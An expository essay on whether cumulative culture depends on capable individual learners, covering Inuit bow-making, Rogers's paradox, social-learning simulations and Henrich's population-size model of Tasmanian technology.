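# Whether Cumulative Culture Needs Capable Individual Learners

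## What is the dispute about?

Cumulative culture is behaviour or technology that people learn from one another and that improves over repeated rounds of change and copying, until it goes beyond what any one person could invent. An example is the hunting bow of the Central Inuit, who lived along the Arctic coast of Canada. Hunters on open ground have to shoot caribou from far away, so they need a bow that can drive a heavy arrow fast. The simplest such bow is a long stave of dense, elastic wood like yew, but the Central Inuit had no yew. They had horn, antler and driftwood that was mostly spruce, and they made short bows. A short bow bends more sharply than a long one, so it is more likely to break when the bowyer thickens it for extra power.

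*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how Inuit bowyers dealt with this. They made the bow thin from front to back, wide near the centre and tapering toward the tips. They curved it backward, so that stringing it produced a compound shape that stores more energy. They also lashed a web of sinew to its back, the side away from the archer, which stretches when the bow is drawn. Wood, horn and antler withstand squeezing better than stretching, so the sinew takes the strain where the bow is weakest. Bowyers elsewhere glued the sinew on, but the Inuit probably had no glue that worked in the damp and cold.

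It is hard to picture one person with a heap of driftwood inventing the bow from nothing. The dispute is about how people came to make it. One explanation is that individuals understood enough about wood and sinew to invent improvements and explain them to others. The other is that people copied earlier bows with variations and kept what worked, a process that could run for generations without anyone understanding the result.

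Boyd and colleagues recount two episodes to show that such knowledge is too much for individuals to work out. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's expedition, the best-equipped British polar expedition yet, at King William Island, in Netsilik Inuit territory. The name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", which suggests that food was available, but everyone on the expedition died of starvation, scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903 and survived, having learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. But Franklin's men were stranded sailors with about two years to learn, so their failure is weak evidence about what healthy people could invent in a lifetime.

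The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears, and custom required the survivors to bury the tools with them. The survivors still lived among the animals these tools were used to catch, and they remembered the tools, but for about forty years they failed to recreate them. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, and the Polar Inuit took them up at once. This is good evidence that a small group can't invent a kayak in nearly two generations, but it doesn't show how the first kayak makers did it.

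### What makes culture cumulative

Researchers have used the term "cumulative culture" in several senses. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, compared published definitions and identified four core conditions: (1) someone changes a behaviour or a product of behaviour, (2) others take up the change through social learning, (3) the change improves performance, and (4) these steps repeat, producing successive improvements. Meerkat pups learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, which experimenters had introduced, but this does not meet the fourth condition because the habit never developed further. Changing fashions in first names do not meet the third, because people copy and vary names without improving anything.

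The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, a device that allows movement in only one direction. One person makes a primitive version of a tool, a later user improves it, and others adopt the improvement, perhaps without change for many generations, until somebody improves it again. Unlike a good ratchet, culture can slip back, as it did among the Polar Inuit. *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) names small or isolated populations and lost contact with knowledgeable people as causes of such losses.

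The four conditions define cumulative culture in the weak sense, as improvement over generations. Homing pigeons satisfy all four when their route gets shorter as experienced birds fly with naive ones, round after round. The strong sense also requires a result that no single individual could have invented. *Cumulative culture in nonhumans* reports that Dean and colleagues applied this criterion mostly to primates and found no nonhuman species that met it. Mesoudi and Thornton prefer to treat the strong sense as a consequence of further features common in human technology. Techniques come to depend on earlier techniques, lineages of tools branch and recombine, people put old designs to new uses, and inventions create demand for other inventions. These features make a body of technique increasingly hard to learn, whereas the pigeons' refined route is no harder to learn than the original and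 may be easier.

They also point out that nobody can test the strong sense directly, because that would require watching a Robinson Crusoe who had grown up without any culture for his whole life. Laboratory volunteers have already learned a great deal from other people, and they stay for only a few hours. So most of the experiments bear on the weak sense, although the dispute about human technology concerns the strong one.

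Social learning, which the definition relies on, is learning that others influence through what they do, make or teach. Individual learning is learning from one's own trials or reasoning, without information from others. Most real cases involve both, and *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* treats learning as usually a hybrid of trial and error and social input. For example, an apprentice who copies his uncle's bow and then breaks three of his own has learned in both ways.

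Social learners can imitate, reproducing someone's actions step by step, or emulate, aiming for the same result by whatever steps they can find. In experiments that Boyd and colleagues describe, an adult opens a puzzle box with some actions that work and some that do nothing. Children copy all of them, even those that look unnecessary, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones and so open the box more efficiently. But copying every step would also preserve one that matters for a reason nobody can see, whereas a learner who emulates has to figure out the missing steps alone. Many researchers have therefore held that cumulative culture requires imitation or teaching. Derex notes that emulation has been enough in experiments with fairly simple tools, where learners can work out how to make the object by examining the finished one.

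### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

The anthropologists Tooby and DeVore introduced the idea of a "cognitive niche" in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling* (1987). A niche is roughly the role an organism plays in its ecosystem. The psychologist Pinker used the idea in *The cognitive niche* (2010) to answer Alfred Russel Wallace, the codiscoverer of natural selection, who had claimed that abstract intelligence was of no use to ancestral humans.

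The cognitive niche hypothesis is the view that human technology and expansion rest mainly on evolved individual reasoning. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison, and the animals that eat it evolve countermeasures over many generations. Pinker argues that humans get round these defences by reasoning about cause and effect and by acting together. They can devise a trap, or a way to remove a poison, within one lifetime, while their prey can respond only as fast as natural selection allows. This reasoning draws on intuitive theories of objects and forces, of living things and of other minds. Proponents of the hypothesis call the ability "improvisational intelligence" and contrast it with the "dedicated intelligence" of other animals, which handles a fixed set of problems.

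Pinker gives the example of an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö, which the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described. The hunters had smoked the burrow and dug several holes without finding the animal. One of them then knotted the end of a long vine and twirled it down the burrow while his companions listened at the ground for the knot and marked where they heard it. He pulled the vine out and laid it along the line of the burrow, and the others dug at the marked spot and found the armadillo on the first attempt. Some of this was surely reasoning, but it is harder to know whether the vine trick was new to these hunters. Pinker himself calls their feats partly inherited and partly improvised.

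He concedes much more than that to learning from others. He accepts that people get their tools by both discovery and learning, that language lets them build on other people's lucky accidents as well as their strokes of genius, and that the Inuit owed their success in the far north much more to parkas and kayaks than to changes in their bodies. But he finds it superfluous to give cultural evolution, beyond "what we call 'history'", a primary role in explaining how human mental mechanisms evolved. Someone could accept this claim about the origin of minds and still think that the bow was developed mostly through copying and selection.

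Boyd and colleagues deny that people could have produced the bow by reasoning alone. According to their cultural niche hypothesis, human technology and expansion rest mainly on improvements that people accumulated through social learning and often understood poorly. A central part of the mechanism is selective copying, in which people copy more successful individuals or artefacts more often than less successful ones. On this view, people who use the resulting tools often don't know why a design includes some element or whether a different design would be better.

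They also concede that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning, causal reasoning and working out what others think, and that causal understanding helps a copier ignore irrelevant features, such as the colour of a bow. In their view, people do well to learn for themselves when the evidence is clear and easy to get, and they sometimes experiment with what they have inherited. A later defence of the same position, *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, gives individual learning and creativity a "key role". In this account, individual intelligence is "relatively weak", but a whole population that applies it over generations outdoes any single genius.

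Both camps think that people reason and that people copy. They disagree about whether an understanding of how a tool works spreads with the tool. On the cognitive account, some individuals figure out why a tool works, and others acquire that understanding when they acquire the tool. On the cultural account, a tool can spread and improve even if the people who adopt it don't learn why it works, or if nobody ever knew. Derex calls it an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

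### What a learner has to be able to do

The dispute arises partly because the phrase "capable learner" covers at least five different abilities. One is causal understanding, which means knowing enough about why a design works to predict the effect of changing it. A bow maker with this ability could predict that adding sinew to the belly of the bow, the side that gets squeezed, would do little good. Another is accurate copying, which doesn't require this understanding. Central Inuit women sewed waterproof boots with a complicated double stitch, using bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. A learner who copied this exactly would have dry feet whether or not she knew why the narrow holes mattered.

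Judging which variant is better may take no more than noticing that your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours. Producing promising variants means making changes that are more likely to help than random ones. Such changes can come from causal understanding, but a hunch or an analogy with another tool might also be enough. The last ability is planning for delayed reward. The best winter parkas came from caribou killed in autumn, so somebody had to hunt the caribou and cure the hides before the worst of the cold. Learning itself can be slow to bring rewards. Pinker cites data on hunter-gatherers in which men do not produce as many calories as they consume until age 18, and their output peaks at 32.

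A learner can have one of these without the rest, and not every member of a population needs all of them. Boyd and colleagues imagine a hunter who happens to see how the colour and texture of ice relate to its stability on a windy day after a thaw. Most people never see the connection so clearly, but they can copy the hunter. Mesoudi and Thornton's four conditions include a source of change, transmission and improvement, but not causal understanding, though it may still be what makes the changes good. They doubt that a search for one underlying capacity, or even one suite of capacities, will succeed.

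People who say that cumulative culture does not need capable learners can therefore mean quite different things:

1. Nobody need understand the finished design.
2. Learners need only simple, general abilities, such as telling a better result from a worse one.
3. The process needs no individual learning at all.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and evidence for the first does not establish the third. Suppose that no Inuit bowyer ever understood the whole bow. Each of them might still have known that a thinner limb is easier to draw, or that sinew is hard to tear. Such scraps of knowledge would have guided what each one tried, and a long series of sensible small changes could have led to a bow that baffled everybody who contributed to it. The bow would then owe a great deal to individual reasoning, although no individual understood it. Or the bowyers might have had no theory at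 all and simply tried things until something shot farther. That is still individual learning. (Volunteers have sped up a wheel in the laboratory without coming to understand it better, but they could see how fast each version ran.)

Even if today's makers cannot explain a feature of a tool, the person who introduced it may have had a good reason, which later copiers lost while keeping the feature. The makers' ignorance would therefore count against the cognitive account where it holds that understanding spreads along with the tool, but not against the idea that reasoning produced the change.

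In their paper's boldest sentence, Boyd and colleagues write that learners who take different elements from different successful teachers can build up complex adaptations "without any intelligence", except for what it takes to tell the better teachers from the worse ones. This claim about simple abilities still assumes that the learners can judge teachers and copy well enough to keep what they have chosen, and that they live among people whose bows already differ.

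If individual learning played no part, new variants would have to come from something like copying mistakes, which Mesoudi and Thornton count as a possible source of change. Something other than a learner's judgement would then have to remove the bad ones; perhaps hunters with poor bows would starve and leave fewer apprentices. This account is coherent, but a bowyer's inability to explain his bow is not evidence that bows developed this way.

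It is also unclear whether advanced artificial intelligence must come from one powerful AI system's own learning and reasoning, or could come from a population of weaker systems that share their results and keep the best. The answer depends on which of the five abilities the process needs, and on whether each member must have them or the population and its procedures can supply them.

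## How can copying and selection improve a design nobody understands?

Suppose a bowyer makes three copies of his uncle's bow. His handiwork and his driftwood vary, so each copy differs a little from the original. He tests all three, keeps the one that shoots an arrow farthest, and gives it to his nephew, who uses it as the pattern for three more. Each generation inherits a design, changes it, compares the results and keeps the best one. The bowyer has to be able to copy a bow and tell a long shot from a short one, but he doesn't need to know which difference made the arrow go farther, or why.

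The psychologist Donald Campbell described the general form of this procedure in 1960 and called it blind variation and selective retention. It requires a source of variants, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving and reproducing the selected ones. "Blind" means that whoever produces the variants doesn't know in advance which will succeed. Some variants can still be more likely than others. A bowyer who always makes the limbs of his bows a bit thick is working blind if he doesn't know whether thickness helps.

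Campbell thought the procedure applied to far more than tools. *Without Miracles*, a book about selection theories of knowledge, quotes his claim that it is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". The book warns that some versions of the claim are true by definition, since anyone who goes beyond what they know can't yet know what will work. In a later paper, *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell argued that this form of explanation suits any case where one thing has come to fit another, in biology or elsewhere.

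Gabora (2013) objects that the procedure is a bad description of how one person creates something. When a painter makes a series of sketches, each sketch changes the standards by which she judges the next, so the sketches never compete under a single test. This seems right about Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. But the cultural account of the bow needs only bows that can be compared under a single test, such as three that a hunter shoots on the same afternoon.

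### Selection can outweigh bad copying

Copying and selection can improve a design even if copying makes designs worse on average. Suppose each copy is equally likely to score 3 points worse than the original or 1 point better, so the average copy is 1 point worse. If each maker produces one copy and passes it on, the design loses about a point per generation until it is useless.

Now let each maker produce k copies and pass on the best. The best copy is worse than the original only if all k of them are, which has probability (1/2)^k. The expected change per generation is therefore

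−3 × (1/2)^k + 1 × (1 − (1/2)^k) = 1 − 4(1/2)^k.

| Copies made (k) | Chance that all are worse | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +0.875 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | +0.996 |

With three copies, the design gains about 10 points over twenty generations, even though the copying is just as inaccurate as before. So inaccurate copying, or low copying fidelity, doesn't by itself prevent improvement.

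The comparison has to be fairly reliable. Suppose a maker with three copies picks the best one with probability q and otherwise picks at random. The expected change is then 0.5q − (1 − q), or 1.5q − 1, so the design improves only if q is above two-thirds. Keeping the original also helps a great deal. If a maker with k copies can return to the original whenever every copy is worse, the expected change is 1 − (1/2)^k, which is half a point even with a single copy. The Polar Inuit had no original to return to because they had buried their kayaks.

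The example optimistically assumes that half of all changes are improvements. If only one copy in a hundred were better, a maker would need 138 copies before the expected change became positive. One bowyer could not make that many, but a large population might, and people whose guesses are better than chance might need fewer. If no change is ever an improvement, selection achieves nothing however many copies people make, because they can only choose among those copies.

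### Copying without selection

With k = 1, people copy and pass on whatever they get. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers studied a related case, in which copying is perfectly accurate but the environment changes. He imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose environment has two possible states, each calling for a different behaviour. A snerdwump's fitness, roughly its expected number of offspring, is w + b if its behaviour suits the environment and w − b if it doesn't. In each generation something disturbs the environment with probability u, and after a disturbance both states are equally likely.

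Some snerdwumps are individual learners. They always find the right behaviour, but finding it costs them a fraction c of the benefit b, in time, energy or danger, so their fitness is

w + b(1 − c).

The others copy a random member of the previous generation. (Rogers also allows copying to have a cost, which I leave out here as it doesn't change the argument.) How well a copier does depends on how old its information is. It may have copied a copier, who had copied another copier, and so on back to somebody who actually looked at the environment. If p is the share of copiers, the chain goes back exactly t generations with probability p^(t−1)(1 − p). The information is still good if nothing has disturbed the environment in that time, which has probability (1 − u)^t. If something has, the copier is as likely to be wrong as right and gains nothing on average. Adding up over all values of t gives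 copiers a fitness of

w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

If w = b = 1, c = 0.5 and u = 0.2, individual learners have a fitness of 1.5. The first copier has a fitness of 1.8, because it gets information one generation old without the 0.5 loss of fitness from individual learning. Natural selection therefore favours copying. But as copiers spread, their information gets older. If everyone copied, nobody would be watching the environment and fitness would drop to 1, the same as guessing. Copiers and individual learners have equal fitness when three-quarters of the population copies, and that fitness is 1.5, the same as before copying evolved.

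This result depends little on the particular numbers. Individual learners do equally well whatever others do, so if copiers do better than them when rare and worse when common, the population settles at the mix where both do equally well, which is no better than if everyone learned individually. As the tutorial *Model 18* explains, this contradicts the common claim that culture is on average good for individuals and populations, and it has become known as Rogers's paradox.

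Rogers did not conclude that human culture is useless. He took it for granted that culture had let people live far outside the habitats of their primate ancestors, and he asked which feature missing from his model could account for it. He listed four omissions:

1. Successful individuals are no more likely than others to serve as models for copiers.
2. Learners have no bias toward useful behaviours.
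3. Nobody improves on what they copied, so inherited information only decays.
4. Nobody chooses between copying and individual learning according to how good the available information is.

Snerdwumps inherit behaviour, but they don't compare it with alternatives or build on it. They do little of what the bowyer does with his three bows. Rogers's result is strong evidence against the idea that copying is enough because it saves effort, but it doesn't show what happens when people copy selectively.

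### Copiers who also check

In a 1995 paper, Boyd and Richerson argued that culture raises average fitness if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate, which can happen in two ways. First, people can learn selectively, copying unless their own experience gives a clear answer. They then learn for themselves mostly when it is easy, and the population still gets fresh information. Second, learning can be cumulative. Someone who can add three improvements in a lifetime will end with three if she starts from nothing, but thirty-three if she starts from a teacher's thirty. She then reaches a result that no isolated learner could reach with the same effort.

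A simpler strategy also escapes the paradox. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, added individuals who first copy and then learn for themselves if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Suppose, using the numbers above, that the whole population does this without mistakes. Everyone in the previous generation ended up with the right behaviour, so copying fails only if the environment has since switched, which happens in one generation out of ten. Everyone then learns individually, which reduces their fitness by 0.5. Average fitness is 2 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 1.95, compared with 1.5 for a population of individual learners.

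In their own model, Enquist and colleagues allowed both kinds of learning to go wrong. Critical learners always did better than pure copiers and typically did better than pure individual learners. Other strategies could not displace them unless copying was very inaccurate, the environment changed a great deal, or copying reduced fitness much more than individual learning did. These results depended little on how often individual learning succeeded, so critical learners don't need to be especially good at finding solutions on their own.

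Learners do need to recognise a bad solution. *Rogers paradox a solution*, a programming exercise based on this model, simulates 1,000 individuals for 200 generations. Critical learners take over almost completely, and average fitness rises above that of a population of individual learners. But in the program, each critical learner always knows whether the behaviour it copied is right, and finding out doesn't reduce its fitness. Hunters can judge a bow almost as easily. They would find it much harder to judge a food that poisons people slowly, because the harm appears long after the meal and could have many causes.

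According to a post on the blog Cognition and Culture, the solutions to Rogers's paradox all basically rely on individuals who learn both socially and individually. If that is right, these models don't support the idea that cumulative culture needs no individual learning. They do suggest that an individual can get by with a little individual learning, used at the right time.

### The social learning strategies tournament

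In 2010, Luke Rendell, Kevin Laland and colleagues reported a computer tournament designed to find out when copying is advantageous. They borrowed the format from earlier tournaments that had been useful for studying how cooperation evolves. They invited people to submit strategies for simulated agents and received 104 entries.

Each agent could acquire any of 100 behaviours. Their payoffs varied widely, with a few very good ones and many poor ones, and changed over time. In every round an agent made one of three moves. It could innovate, which taught it a new behaviour at random. It could observe, which taught it something another agent was doing, with possible errors about both the behaviour and its payoff. Or it could exploit, which meant performing a behaviour it already knew and collecting the payoff. An agent therefore earned nothing in any round it spent learning. Agents died at random,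 and those that had earned more were more likely to leave offspring with the same strategy.

The winning entry, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing others, and it gave less weight to information the older it was. Most theory at the time had predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would win. Strategies that copied heavily did well even when copying took no less time than innovating.

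In the tournament, selection took place even when a copier was bad at choosing whom to observe, or observed somebody at random, because agents tended to perform the best behaviour they knew for their own benefit. The copier was therefore choosing from behaviours that others had already sorted through. The snerdwumps' copiers had no such help, because each snerdwump had just one behaviour and performed it whether it worked or not.

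The winner still needed a source of new behaviours. Some came from copying errors, when an observer acquired a behaviour that nobody had shown it, and others came from rival entries that innovated. So the tournament is good evidence that most learners can do without innovating, but not that a whole population can. It is also a limited model of technology, because each behaviour was a separate item with its own payoff, and none was built out of earlier ones. Finding the best of the hundred behaviours is unlike making a sinew-backed bow, whose parts have to suit one another.

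### A model in which thinking less works better

Designs with interacting parts are harder to improve, because a change that improves one part can ruin another. Miu and Morgan (2020) simulated this problem in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*. Their agents had to learn ten steps and choose one of ten options for each. Every option had a base payoff, usually a small one. An agent's actual payoff for a step also depended on its choices for the two preceding steps. The further apart the option numbers were, the more payoff the agent lost.

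The size of the loss determined how hard the task was. If an option was one place away from the option at a preceding step, the agent lost about 2% of that payoff in the easy version, 39% in the moderate version, and nearly all of it in the hard version.

The agents differed in foresight. Near-sighted agents looked only at what an option would earn at its own step, given any earlier choices. Mid-sighted agents also considered the following step, and long-sighted agents considered the following two, which could mean comparing 1,000 combinations at once. The first generation of every population worked out its choices by this reasoning alone. Later generations inherited choices in one of three ways:

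- In refinement, an agent took over all ten steps from one random member of the previous generation and then used its own reasoning to improve them. This is guided variation, in which learners make changes in a direction they expect to be better.
- In recombination, an agent copied each step separately from one of its "parents", a few members of the previous generation. Parents with higher total payoffs were more likely to be copied from, and the agent did no reasoning.
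- The combined method was recombination followed by refinement.

After 60 generations, the three methods gave similar results on easy tasks. On hard tasks, the best results came from populations of long-sighted agents that stopped using their foresight after the first generation and relied on recombination alone. They scored 12% higher than equally long-sighted agents that recombined and then refined.

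Miu and Morgan trace this to how the two methods select. An agent that refines its steps judges each change by the interactions it can see, and even a long-sighted agent doesn't see all of them. It finds a small improvement that fits badly with other agents' choices, so the next round of recombination produces worse sets. Populations using the combined method often settled on a single set of choices, with the same option repeated at every step, even when better sets existed. Recombination instead favours options from agents whose whole set of choices performed well, so the surviving options tend to work well with the others in circulation. To check this, Miu and Morgan randomly shuffled the options left after 60 generations. The shuffled sets performed better when they came from populations that had used recombination alone.

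This is about the clearest demonstration that selection can handle interactions no individual understands, but intelligence still mattered a great deal. Near-sighted agents gained the most from culture, relative to what they could achieve alone, but on hard tasks with the combined method, long-sighted agents still scored 55% higher. Recombination also can't introduce an option that nobody has, so apart from random copying errors, the first generation's reasoning supplied every option that later generations selected from.

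The model also assumes that even the least intelligent agents can tell payoffs apart accurately, so all of them could judge results, and they differed in how much of the task they understood. The populations typically ended only about 10% above the baseline of a long-sighted agent working alone, partly because the task was finite and a clever agent could come close to a good solution at once. Miu and Morgan expect that a mixture of agents who recombine and agents who refine would do better than either kind alone, but they didn't test a mixture.

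Their results also qualify the lesson about bad copying, because payoffs dropped considerably when each copied step had a one in ten chance of changing at random. They fell most in populations that relied on recombination alone. Most random changes are bad on a hard task, and each agent made only one set of choices per generation, so selection had trouble removing errors as fast as they appeared. Refinement repaired some of the damage. An agent that understands part of a design can notice that a copied step is wrong, so thinking may still be useful even where it is a poor way to find improvements.

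### Sharing mistakes and sharing successes

In all these models, learners can get some information about how well a behaviour works, although copiers in Rogers's model don't use it. The neuroscientists Kingsley Cox and Paul Adams asked what happens when learners share answers but can't tell good ones from bad. Each of their learners is a single artificial neuron whose two inputs are mixtures of two hidden signals. The neuron has to find the weights that recover one of these signals. It can learn from the inputs alone, or it can adjust its output to be closer to another neuron's. Cox and Adams made learning from the inputs slightly imprecise, as they think it must be in a brain where synapses are packed closely together. This imprecision, which they call crosstalk, creates a false solution where a neuron can get stuck.

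In *A Minimal Model of the Interaction of Social and Individual learning* (2020), the model neurons learned from one another indiscriminately. Sharing made them converge, but on the false solution as readily as on the true one. With enough crosstalk, all of them ended at the false solution even if some had started at the true one. Cox and Adams compare this to Rogers's paradox, since in both cases copying helps only if those copied have learned something correct.

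They then made learning selective. Cox and Adams (2023), in *Shedding light on social learning*, multiplied the speed at which a neuron learns from a teacher by a factor they call "light", equal to

a(cos φ)^b,

where φ is the angle between the teacher's weights and the correct weights, and a and b set the strength of the effect. A teacher at the correct solution has φ = 0 and the greatest influence. They started one neuron at the true solution and one at the false solution, with crosstalk of 0.08. Without light, both neurons ended at the false solution in every run. With light, this happened in only 1.6% of runs. There was still a limit: without light, the two outcomes were equally likely at crosstalk of 0.07, and light raised that point to 0.10.

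After studying how neurons avoid failure, Cox and Adams (2026), in *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, examined how they replace a good solution with a better one. They removed the crosstalk and gave the neurons two correct solutions, one easier to find than the other. When 100 isolated neurons started from random weights, about 70% found the easier solution and 30% the harder one. Cox and Adams then stipulated that the harder solution was more useful, and started one neuron there and 99 at the easier solution. With indiscriminate sharing, the one neuron switched to the easier solution. With strong enough light, all 99 switched to the harder one, even though each was paired with another neuron from the majority about 99% of the time when it learned socially.

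Cox and Adams call this rather surprising, but I think the formula explains most of it. The two solutions are at right angles, so a teacher at the easier one has cos φ = 0 and therefore no light. The 99 neurons had almost no influence on each other, and the single pioneer was the only effective teacher. The simulation does show that a very small amount of well-directed copying can overcome each neuron's tendency to stay at the easier solution.

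They conclude that the key conditions for cumulative culture are selective copying and its interaction with individual learning, not high copying fidelity. The best-of-three example also supports this. But light depends on the distance to the correct answer, which no neuron can work out from its own inputs, so the program supplies it. Cox and Adams suggest that prestige, trust or science could play this role among people, but they leave open how any of these would come to favor correct answers. A population that gave prestige to the wrong neurons would presumably spread their mistakes faster. Also, nearly a third of isolated neurons found the harder solution on their own, so the population reached nothing beyond an individual's ability. Cox and Adams say they are now investigating whether a more complicated version could.

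## Can a larger population make up for weaker learners?

A larger population might make up for weaker learners because it produces more copies to choose from. If eighty apprentices each copy a bow, their community can keep the best of eighty, while a bowyer who makes three copies alone has only three to choose from, even if he works as hard and copies as accurately as any of them. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) gives two more reasons why numbers might help. A large population has more inventors, and it is less likely to lose a skill by chance, as when the only two people who know it die in one winter.

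### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, expressed the argument as a formula. Suppose N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in their community, where skill is a number that measures, for example, how straight an arrow someone can make. Learners typically fall short of that person by an amount a, which is large if the skill is hard to copy. But their results vary, with a spread of b, so occasionally a learner surpasses that person through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. The next generation then copies whoever is best.

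Henrich gives the results a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the side of high skill. Its average is 0.577b above its peak, so the average learner falls short of the master by a − 0.577b. The best of N people is b ln N above the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm. Choosing the best person to copy therefore raises average skill by b ln N, and imperfect copying lowers it by a − 0.577b:

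change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N).

Skill improves if N is greater than exp(a/b − 0.577).

| a/b | Learners who outdo the master | Learners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 21 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 83 |
| 7 | 1 in 1,097 | 616 |
| 9 | 1 in 8,104 | 4,550 |

In every row, the skill holds steady if slightly more than one learner outdoes the master every two generations. Lowering a/b by 1 has the same effect as making the population 2.7 times larger, so a community of 83 with an a/b of 5 maintains the skill as well as a community of 616 with an a/b of 7.

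The community does better with a larger b, that is, when learners make varied mistakes rather than all making the same one. Learners in the model don't have to understand how arrows work, but the model still involves individual learning, because Henrich attributes improvements to "lucky errors and occasional experiments".

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania, an island about 200 km from the Australian mainland. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears.

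Some of the difference seems to have arisen after the separation. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared from the record, while stone tools became somewhat finer. Fish bones also disappeared, though Henrich acknowledges a suggestion that they came from the stomachs of seals and that the Tasmanians never fished.

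The formula can explain both the losses and the improvements even if Tasmanians were no less intelligent than anyone else. Henrich estimates that about 800 of them could have been learners of a given skill. A pool of 800 can sustain skills with a ratio up to 7.3, while a pool of 4,000 could sustain skills with a ratio up to 8.9. If isolation shrank the pool from 4,000 to 800, skills between those limits would decay, and easier ones would keep improving, but more slowly.

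Other archaeologists have argued that the Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth making. Perhaps grease and ochre kept out the cold better than clothes, and seals were better food than fish. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder place and hunted similar animals, yet they had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn clothing and bark canoes. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and in contact with larger groups to the north. This is a good argument against blaming the climate, though two places can differ in many ways besides population.

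In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object to the evidence of loss. They write that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making harder things, such as woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes. (Henrich describes the canoes as crude rafts that women towed by swimming alongside.) If Vaesen and colleagues are right, the Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

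In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. They did point out that a simple bone tool can be part of a more complex technology. Henrich had suggested that Tasmanians used bone tools to make warm clothing, which would be a more serious loss than the tools alone. But this use is inferred from wear on similar tools elsewhere, and nobody has found the clothes. Many of the other "lost" items may never have existed on the island. Tasmania may therefore illustrate the model, but it is weak evidence for it.

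### Whom people copy

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In simulations, they found no link between population size and skill when people copied the majority or only their parents. When people copied at random, the link appeared only within a certain range of population sizes. Field studies suggest that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents.

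Henrich and colleagues reply that a child begins by learning from a parent and later turns to someone who is clearly better. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, yet the same study reported that young men learned to hunt elephants from great elephant hunters. The Aka had also recently taken up the crossbow, which they couldn't have learned from their ancestors. In a larger population, a learner is more likely to meet someone skilled enough to be worth the effort of copying.

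An earlier model by Powell and colleagues had used this two-step process, with much the same results as Henrich's. Henrich had also extended his own formula to the case where a fraction p of learners copies the best person and the rest copy their parents. He found that change becomes slower but the number of learners needed stays the same. His calculation assumes that children who copy their parents lose nothing on average. If they lose as much as everyone else, what matters is how many people copy the best person, so the population must be about 1/p times larger. With a ratio of 5, for example, it needs 167 people instead of 83 if half of them copy the best, and 833 if a tenth do. Vaesen and colleagues are right that the effect disappears when nobody copies selectively, but a modest amount of selective copying is enough to restore it.

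Henrich and colleagues also cite a field study by Bell (2015), who estimated a and b from women in Tonga learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. Their skills followed the Gumbel distribution, and the estimates suggested that the technique could decay if the instructors weren't skilled enough. It had died out in Tonga after European contact, and weavers were reconstructing it with the help of a tattered museum specimen. For most skills, a and b haven't been measured, so the numbers in the table can't be checked.

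The formula describes how well people do something, but not how they respond when they get worse at it. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a village that catches 100 fish a day with nets and, after an epidemic, only 90. The survivors could keep using nets, because there are fewer people to feed, or they could practise more. Henrich and colleagues answer that some losses are all or nothing, since a bow without a bowstring is useless however well someone has shaped the wood. Both kinds of loss surely happen, so a decline in skill does not necessarily reduce the number of tools people use.

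### Counting tools and counting people

If the model is right, larger populations should have more tools and more complex ones. Two early tests on continents found no support for this. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, thought these tests uninformative because nobody knew how much contact the groups had had with one another. They instead compared the fishing and shellfishing tools that ten Pacific island societies used around the time of early European contact, counting the tools and the parts in each. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off the reef counted as one part and a bamboo crab trap as sixteen. The data set also classed each society's contact with other islands as high or low, according to RDocumentation. Islands with more people had more kinds of tools and more complex ones.

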